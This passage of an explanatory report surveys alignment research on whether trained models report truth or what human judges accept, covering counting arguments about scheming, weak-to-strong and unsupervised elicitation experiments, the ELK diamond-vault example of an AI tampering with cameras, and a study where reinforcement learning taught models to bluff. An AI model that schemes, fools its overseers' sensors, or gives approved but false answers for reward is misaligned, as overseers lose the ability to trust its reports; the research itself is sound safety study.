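Developers can use this to make models more careful, and it gives us reason to expect good behaviour out of distribution. But a question that humans can't check may be familiar to the model. A strong coding assistant could know a lot about the flaws in its own million-line program, and then unfamiliarity would not push it towards a cautious default. In the trivia experiment, someone also had to decide which answers to reward on unfamiliar questions. If human raters had preferred confident guesses, the same mechanism would have taught the model to guess confidently.

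### A proof nobody had

AI systems can also solve problems that no human has solved, so existing human solutions clearly don't limit what a trained model can do. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

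Nobody had to trust Claude's judgement, though, because the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to make sure that the formal statement in any proof of this kind matches the conjecture, but that is a much shorter job than reading the proof.

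Lean could therefore check the proof, even though no human could have checked it by reading. The proof shows that skill can extend far beyond known solutions, but it can't show how often Claude was wrong along the way, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. It also can't distinguish a model that gives true answers from one that gives whatever the checker accepts, because with a checker this reliable, both have to produce a valid proof. A question such as whether a new AI system is safe to deploy has no formal statement for a computer to check.

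### Can anyone count the bad rules?

Some arguments for pessimism start from the number of ways training could go wrong. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith used a version of this in a report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer could have almost any goal and still earn high rewards, while an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so. So there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers that training could produce.

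Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but real networks generalize to new addition problems.

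Neural networks generalize well even though they can also represent bad rules, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to learn such rules. The resulting networks often had weights close to those of a good network, but ordinary training didn't lead to them and reached 98.5% accuracy on the test set. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of bad rules doesn't indicate how likely training is to find one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

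Their critics answered that few people defend a count in which every rule is equally likely. As others in the discussion explain it, Evan Hubinger's corrected version counts the ways to implement each rule. If a program has 20 bits, a rule that needs only 10 of them leaves 10 free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs implement it. A rule that needs 15 leaves five free, so only 32 programs do. This count favours simple rules and correctly predicts that networks will generalize. Wilson similarly argues that weight settings that generalize well vastly outnumber those that overfit. A pessimist can accept all the evidence against overfitting and still think that most of the simple rules are bad.

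That reply saves the argument but changes it. One commenter objected that once some rules are much more likely than others, it isn't clear what counting them adds. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The pessimist now has to show that the likely rules are bad. A few randomly placed coins were enough to redirect the CoinRun agent, which suggests that the likely rules sometimes aren't bad. Another commenter argued that under any reasonable weighting, most of the rules that fit would still generalize in unwanted ways. The first commenter asked why this wouldn't also rule out the image classifiers and assistants that already work.

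Overfitting is also the wrong comparison, because an ordinary test set exposes it. A bird classifier that relies on the background passes that test, as does a model that gives whatever answers human checkers accept. A capable schemer would also pass, by giving the right answers on purpose. The success of deep learning is strong evidence that training avoids rules that fail the ordinary test, but it doesn't show which of the passing rules a model learns.

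Belrose and Pope partly anticipate this. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots, when the dots around it are usually flies. In their view, evolution didn't need to settle this because it only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in situations they are likely to meet, and training has the same fairly easy task. This is a good answer for differences that would never matter in practice. But an honest model and one that gives acceptable answers can differ on questions whose answers no one can check, and people will ask AI systems such questions all the time.

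Belrose and Pope therefore refute a bad argument for expecting failure. Their very low estimate of the probability of scheming needs further support, and they offer some. For example, they argue that networks favour rules whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

### Which systems get into the record

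Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing as people want, or "it wouldn't be economically useful". But deep learning is useful partly because developers fix or drop systems they see generalize badly, so the systems in wide use are mostly those whose visible failures were tolerable.

How reassuring this is depends on whether systems that fail visibly also tend to fail on inputs no one can check. Suppose developers train 100 systems, and 30 fail visibly and 30 fail on uncheckable inputs. The developers drop the 30 with visible failures and keep the other 70.

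| Hidden failures among the 30 dropped systems | Hidden failures among the 70 kept | Share of kept systems |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 15 | 21% |
| 9 (no connection between the two) | 21 | 30% |

In every row, the 70 remaining systems have no visible failures. If visible and hidden failures share a cause, such as a general lack of skill, dropping the systems that fail visibly also removes many hidden failures. But if the hidden failures come from a rule that gives acceptable answers where people can check, dropping those systems may not remove any. Retraining a system on its visible mistakes can be worse than dropping it, because the training may correct only those mistakes.

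The skeptic's evidence is selected too. Researchers look for shortcuts on purpose, and a test that reveals a dramatic failure is more likely to become famous than one that reveals none. The studies by Recht and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues are more balanced, because the researchers ran many models on the same tests and reported both the drops in accuracy and the regularities. But they still used tasks that people had chosen and could label.

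## Experiments that train on weak or easy answers and test on hidden ones

Nobody can score a model on inputs that no one can check, so researchers imitate them by using questions whose answers they know but hide until training is over. Christiano's proposed French experiment has this design. Researchers have since run several versions, which differ in what the model receives in place of the true answers.

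| Design | What the model trains on | What the researchers hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker model's answers, some of them wrong | The true answers |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Correct answers to easy questions | The answers to hard questions |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Questions without answers | All the answers |

Each design relies on the hope that a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge it needs. Training would then only have to elicit that knowledge, which means getting the model to use it in its answers.

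### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned this teacher on true answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger student on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model trained on the true answers, which gave an estimate of the best the student could have done. They called that score the ceiling and measured success by

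performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. As EleutherAI, an AI research group, points out, a student that perfectly imitates its teacher recovers none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task.

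| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last row, reward modelling, is the most relevant to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

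Changes to the training method could often improve the results. On the language tasks, one change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method trains the student on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, rounded to true or false. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually gets 75% of the weight. If the teacher says "true" (1) and the student leans towards "false" (0), the new target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the student can go on answering "false". This helps when the student is right, but it can also keep the teacher's label from correcting a student that is confidently following a shortcut.

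Other tasks needed other methods. In chess, it helped to train a slightly larger model on the teacher's labels, use that model to label data for a still larger one, and repeat. This gave only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without any human ratings, increased the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the quality of an answer more salient to the model.

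### When the teacher's mistakes are easy to copy

A student can beat its teacher only if it doesn't copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 70% of its labels right and its errors are random. In any large group of similar questions, the true answer is still the most common label, so a student that learns the most common label can be right every time. If the teacher is instead always wrong about one recognizable type of question, which makes up 30% of the data, a student that fits the labels as well as possible learns those wrong answers too and scores 70%.

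Burns and colleagues tested two kinds of label error by training simple classifiers, called students, on a language model's internal activity. The students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but improved very little when the labels came from a teacher that used a subset of the students' own features, so that the students could reproduce its answers exactly.

The language models in the main experiments were surprisingly bad at copying their teachers. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. To make copying trivial, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average gap recovered then fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence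 method.

That test is deliberately extreme, since no supervisor writes the expected answer into every question. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text. Those models may then imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. The main results could therefore overstate how well human supervision would work, and the weak-to-strong experiments can't measure by how much.

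They also worried that the students had already seen people do these tasks well. Pretraining text contains many simple science questions with correct answers, but it would not contain knowledge that no human has. To test whether this mattered, they used students that had learned from photographs without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test photographs right. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 41.5% of the gap. Another recovered 57.8%. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without having seen human answers in pretraining, at least when the task is recognizing everyday objects.

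### From third-grade science to college physics

A supervisor who makes mistakes on hard questions can leave those questions out and provide only easy ones with reliable answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well this works. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and maths, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They also defined "hard" in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure was

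supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

All three scores in the formula come from the hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the questions the model trained on, and "untrained" is the same model without any examples. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. In many of these tests, the model received only eight or ten examples in its prompt. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues reasonably conclude that the examples elicited knowledge the model already had.

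Training on easy examples sometimes worked better than training on hard ones, because experts mislabel hard questions more often. One experiment added errors to the labels, assuming that hard questions had twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better on hard questions when trained on easy ones than when trained on hard ones.

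A model can recover 80% of the gap and still be wrong much of the time. If a model scores 50% without examples, 54% with easy examples and 55% with hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap, but the model still gets 46% of the questions wrong.

The choice of baseline also matters when comparing these figures with the weak-to-strong ones. Suppose a weak teacher scores 60%, a strong model scores 75% both before and after training on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is 80%. Burns and colleagues measure from the teacher's score, so by their measure the student has recovered 75% of the gap. Hase and colleagues prefer to measure from the strong model's score before that training, which gives a recovery of 0%. Both figures describe the same final accuracy, but only the second shows that the teacher's labels did not improve it.

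Training on easy examples may work less well as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grows. On college science and maths questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Two results are too few to predict performance on questions beyond all human ability, but the decline suggests that developers shouldn't assume a method that works across one jump in difficulty will work equally well across a much larger one.

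The results were less encouraging for chess. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles that human players found easy, using rating cut-offs from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models did no better on these hard puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. But they improved on many puzzles a little harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of about 1,500. Training on easy puzzles seems to have shifted the models towards the kind of play that solves easy puzzles.

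Hase and colleagues acknowledge that people could reliably label the answers to all their test questions. They also couldn't rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, in which case a model might remember a hard answer instead of working it out.

### Letting the model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model. It scores each set by

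score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, asks the model how probable that label is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose there are 100 proposed solutions to maths problems. If the labels follow a concept the model recognizes, such as correctness, it might give each hidden label a probability of 90%, for a total of 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. If the labels are random, it can only guess, and the total is 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3.

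Calling every solution correct would make the labels perfectly predictable, so the score also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises and usually discards it otherwise. Early on, it accepts some labels that lower the score so that it doesn't get stuck.

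Training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones for judging solutions to maths problems and for judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, it worked better than training on labels from paid online workers. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the results with different code and a different model.

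On the questions about misconceptions, the method mostly found the true answers, even though labels that marked every popular belief as true might also have been quite predictable. It did somewhat worse than training on true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter model.

In another test, the model read two blog posts and had to say which one a man had written. Five human annotators got about 60% right. The model reached 80% with labels it had generated itself, the same as with true labels. This test comes closer than most such experiments to a case that humans can't check, because readers cannot reliably tell the right answer from the text. The researchers could grade the model only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

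Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial assistant. They had it label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a grader on those labels, and trained the assistant to score well with that grader. A separate grader, which Anthropic had built for a more capable model, gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with professional human labels. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This is evidence that the method works at commercial scale, but the evidence comes from a grader's scores, not from a comparison with answers known to be right.

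The method failed when Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The labels were no better than guessing. This was inevitable, since the question gave no hint of the preference, but it shows that coherence leads to concepts that are already salient to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It treats the pretrained model as a kind of code in which likely sets of answers have short descriptions, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description. This is another form of simplicity bias, with the pretrained model determining what counts as simple. If the truth is not the simplest pattern by that measure, the search may find a different one.

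### Consistent answers about a banana

An earlier method made this problem unusually clear. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two versions, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce

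(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0, and it stops the probe from giving 50% to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this test does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it isn't. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms are zero. A probe that counts words can therefore get the same perfect score as a probe that detects the truth.

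The proof shows that such probes exist, but whether training finds them depends on the method's inductive bias, so the researchers ran experiments. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of every prompt. The probes judged the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes identified the extra word perfectly. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data failed in the same way.

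A more realistic version added to each review the opinion of a character called Alice, which was chosen at random. The probes then tracked her opinion. The prompt made it especially prominent by calling her an expert whose answers everybody copied. In a model already trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The model's internal activity still contained information about the reviews themselves, but the method found the more salient feature, which was Alice's opinion.

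### Features more salient than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with more methods and more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods used no labels, others trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and a few combined the two approaches. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy for such methods, because truth is often the most salient feature in those sets.

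In one experiment, researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model maths problems that each came with one correct and one incorrect solution. They then added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A remark that a professor had given the same answer | More than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Within 5 points |
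| Past or future tense instead of the present | Within 2 points |

The professor was right only half the time, so agreeing with the professor was no guide to the answer. The professor's opinion still hurt the methods' performance far more than a change of tense did. Canavan and colleagues suggest that this is because the opinion is more salient to the model. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use these methods on inputs that no one can check, since what an authority believes is likely to be salient there too. But the loss of 10 points was much smaller than the collapse that "Banana" and "Shed" caused, so the methods' answers did not simply match the professor's view.

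A second experiment used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for left or right leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still did. The exceptions were ensembles of over a hundred probes, each based on a different direction in which the model's internal activity varied.

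Some of these statements were probably too obscure for a small model to classify correctly. But lack of knowledge alone would have produced scattered errors rather than answers that followed political leaning. A developer without independent fact-checks could easily have mistaken these answers for the model's assessment of the facts.

The researchers also tested what happens when nearly all the training examples have the same answer, as in detecting rare malicious code. Their training sets were sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe. Most methods scored an AUC of 0.75 or less at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe trained only on comparisons between numbers did best, scoring 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This is a clear success for easy-to-hard generalization, because comparing numbers has little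 to do with computer security. But the same approach scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in the middle. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. This share is 100% if the maths scores are all +1 or −1 and the opinions all get 0, and 50% if the scores vary equally in both groups around the same average. Every method that used no labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, including some that ranked maths solutions quite well, which means their scores were about as extreme for opinions as for maths.

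Mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial, and some methods only learned to tell the two sources apart. But the overconfidence matters in practice, because people could at least treat answers with caution if a method gave low confidence scores to questions the model can't answer.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the model's weights, so the experiments don't show how the confidence method that helped GPT-4 would perform when a professor's opinion is present. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples, instead of the full search that Wen and colleagues used. In earlier work, bootstrapped prompting had produced labels about as accurate as those from the full search.

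### Teachers with a spurious correlation

Spurious correlations also cause problems for weak-to-strong generalization. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers and students whose data contain different shares of a minority group, such as waterbirds on land. The teacher trains on a limited amount of correctly labelled data with some random noise, then labels a separate set of examples. The student trains on these labels, called pseudolabels, as if they were true.

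Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which both networks predict a number. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's data, b the share in the student's data, and t the share in the test. If the student has unlimited pseudolabels and the two networks represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student's advantage over the teacher is proportional to

k + S × [(t − a)² − (b − a)²].

Here k is the number of group-related features the teacher uses, and S measures how clearly the teacher's representation separates the groups. The squared difference between b and a counts against the student. With a balanced test (t = 0.5), a teacher whose data had a minority share of 0.4, k = 1 and S = 20, the formula gives these results:

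| Minority share in the student's data | Student's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 |

In the last row the student is worse than its teacher, and more pseudolabels would not help. For these shares, the advantage disappears when S exceeds 12.5 × k, because the student learns an average of the teacher's answers over its own data, and the teacher is most reliable on the mix of examples it trained on. If the two networks represent the groups in similar ways, the best mix for the student can differ from the teacher's.

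The formula also implies that balancing the student's data to remove a spurious correlation can make the student worse. If the teacher's data had a minority share of 0.1, the student's advantage is 4.2 when its own data have the same share and only 1.0 when they are evenly balanced.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real image classifiers, using Waterbirds and three other benchmarks, in which age was correlated with gender or an object with its background. When the teacher had trained on unbalanced data, students gained most from data that were unbalanced in the same way, and gained less as their data became more balanced. Balanced data were best for students whose teacher had also trained on balanced data.

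The remedy is to train the student on all the pseudolabels, then train it again on only the examples where it is most confident. The second round uses an objective that penalizes the student less for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. When the teacher's data are unbalanced and the student's are balanced, selecting by confidence tends to drop minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data mix. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training.

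Unlike many repairs for shortcuts, this one doesn't require labels for which group each example belongs to, so it is promising for data nobody has inspected. However, the researchers tested it only where they had the true answers. The theory also assumes that the teacher would become fully accurate with enough data, so all its errors come from having too few examples and noisy labels. But a human supervisor who can't follow a question makes a different kind of error, which more examples might not correct.

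### What hidden answers can stand in for

A test with hidden answers can reveal that a method fails. If a professor's remark causes a method to give wrong answers on school maths, there is little reason to trust it on questions where nobody could notice the mistake. The tests can also measure how results change as the teacher gets weaker or the questions get harder, which is a better basis for forecasting than a single score.

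A success is harder to interpret, partly because the hidden answers can influence an experiment before the final test. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the true answers many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. On the language tasks, using the true answers to decide when to stop training recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap, compared with letting training finish. They did not count this as a valid method because nobody could use it on inputs that can't be checked.

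Unsupervised probes also benefit from the true answers. A probe can separate statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and a wrong guess turns 90% accuracy into 10%. Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which group was true, and chose the network layer to examine by its performance on ordinary maths problems. In practice, a few easy questions with known answers might be enough to identify the true group. But if the probe is tracking political leaning, those questions could wrongly suggest that it has found the truth.

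Better substitutes are possible. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model, which would replace a small model's errors with human ones. Hase and colleagues recommend hard questions that are private or newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Another option, as in the blog experiment, is to use facts that somebody recorded but judges can't work out from the material in front of them.

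None of these substitutes reproduces a question whose answer nobody knows. They also can't rule out that a capable model would recognize a test and behave differently when nobody had the answers. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models won't deceive their trainers this way, and Canavan and colleagues leave deliberate interference out of their tests. Even if a model makes only ordinary errors, a method could pass every available test and then fail unnoticed on inputs nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Its developers might not learn that it doesn't work until after a disaster.

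## Truth versus what a human judge would accept

Christiano's two candidate rules, reporting what is true and reporting what a human judge would accept, can give different answers on inputs that no human can check. Later in 2021, he and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center examined in more detail which rule training would produce.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a high-security building. The system's prediction model takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. The system can therefore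 choose a sequence that tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake.

The prediction model must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by training an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable labels only for simple cases, but the researchers hope the reporter will answer honestly in the others too.

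Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator reads the prediction model's internal activity and states what it implies about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
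| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fakes the camera picture and takes the diamond | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training set contains cases like the first two rows. The last row is a conflict case, and anyone labelling it from the video would get it wrong.

The camera view is the same in the first and last rows, so a human simulator has to give the same answer in both. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of entries to a contest on this problem, describes how training could use this to reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening in the building. But a reporter could earn the same reward by responding to some other difference between the two cases.

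### What favours each rule

Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. If a trick of the light fools people in the same way in 200 of 10,000 labelled videos, a perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 98% of them. Discarding the videos people are unsure about would help, but it would leave in any that fooled them without raising doubts.

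If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters get a perfect score and the choice between them depends on inductive bias. A preference for simple rules might produce an honest translator in a small system and a human simulator in a large one. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator only has to locate a few concepts, such as the diamond, in the existing prediction model. But translation may get harder as the prediction model grows, while the complexity of human reasoning stays fixed. If the prediction model represents the room as a mass of atoms, for example, identifying the diamond could take a long calculation.

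Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse work that the prediction model has already done. But they also found a case where this penalty could fail. In their example, a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the prediction model has computed that the camera is rigged, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet predicted whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops there and answers "safe" saves computing time, and no judge would object.

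It can help to have a trusted person plan some tampering and then label the result, since that person knows what really happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and this person exploits one, a colleague watching the video may think of only three others and notice nothing. These labels penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough viewer who checks all 100. The second reporter will still fail when an AI system exploits a weakness no human could have thought of.

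In the report, Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of one way it could fail. They don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, and they even call it plausible on its face that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator.

When the labels are correct, reporting the truth and reporting what a judge would accept must fit them equally well. That follows from logic, but the rest of the argument depends on facts about particular models and judges. Judges' mistakes must be regular enough for a model to learn, which an experiment can measure. The model must also represent the truth in a form that a simple method can read. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* calls this the main foothold for solving the problem. It says that "diamond" has to be a natural concept for the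 prediction model as well as for people, however alien the model is. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this, since knowing the facts helps a model predict text. But pretraining also teaches the model a lot about what people mistakenly believe. Which of the two a particular round of training draws on is another empirical question.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that gives wrong answers still represents the right ones. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, Bob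 accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity, using only the easiest quarter of the questions and only prompts with Alice's name. A probe could fit those labels by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to answer. The researchers tested which one the probes had learned by using the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob's name in the prompt. The best type of probe scored an AUC of 0.79 at picking out true answers. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

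This is good evidence that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while it outputs something else. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on trusted examples, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Using more data could make results worse. Contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method that had trouble with "Banana" and "Shed", recovered 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy examples and 15% when it used all the examples from both characters.

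The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one respect. Fine-tuning trained the models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so keeping track of the truth helped them fit the training data. Nobody can train a model this way on inputs whose right answers people can't check.

### When a bluff pays

Reinforcement learning can reward approval over truth even when the checker never accepts a false proof. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to say whether a computer program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because a program that passes every test may still contain a bug. The model received a fixed reward b for answering "correct", whether or not that was true, and a reward r for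 a confirmed bug.

If a fraction p of the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average, and a bluff earns b. Honesty should therefore survive if

p × r / b > 1.

One of the coding models started with p = 0.735. With r = 1, honesty is rewarded more than bluffing when the reward for "correct" is 0.7 (a ratio of 1.05), and less when it is 0.9 (a ratio of 0.82). The formula worked well as a safety condition. In seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school maths, no model trained with a ratio above 1 ended up bluffing nearly all the time. Many trained with a ratio below 1 did, although a few recovered because training improved their honest attempts quickly enough. But when a higher reward for finding bugs raised the ratio to 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

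On one of the logic puzzles, the researchers also fitted a probe before reinforcement learning began. After training had taught the model to bluff, the same probe could still read the true answer from the model's internal activity. Here, as with Alice and Bob, training changed the model's output without erasing its internal representation of the truth. Evidence that a model represents the truth is therefore not enough for a developer to infer that its answers are honest.

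### A rule that was neither truth nor approval

A model may also learn neither rule from training. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, the graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, an openly available language model, on pairs of responses in which one followed an instruction better than the other. They then tested these models across 69 distribution shifts.

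In some shifts, the test questions were very different from the training data. After training on Python programming, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on easy visual puzzles written out as text, it scored 75% on much harder ones. To separate failed generalization from lack of skill, the researchers divided each score by the accuracy the model reached when trained on the target questions. This measure averaged 85% across these large shifts.

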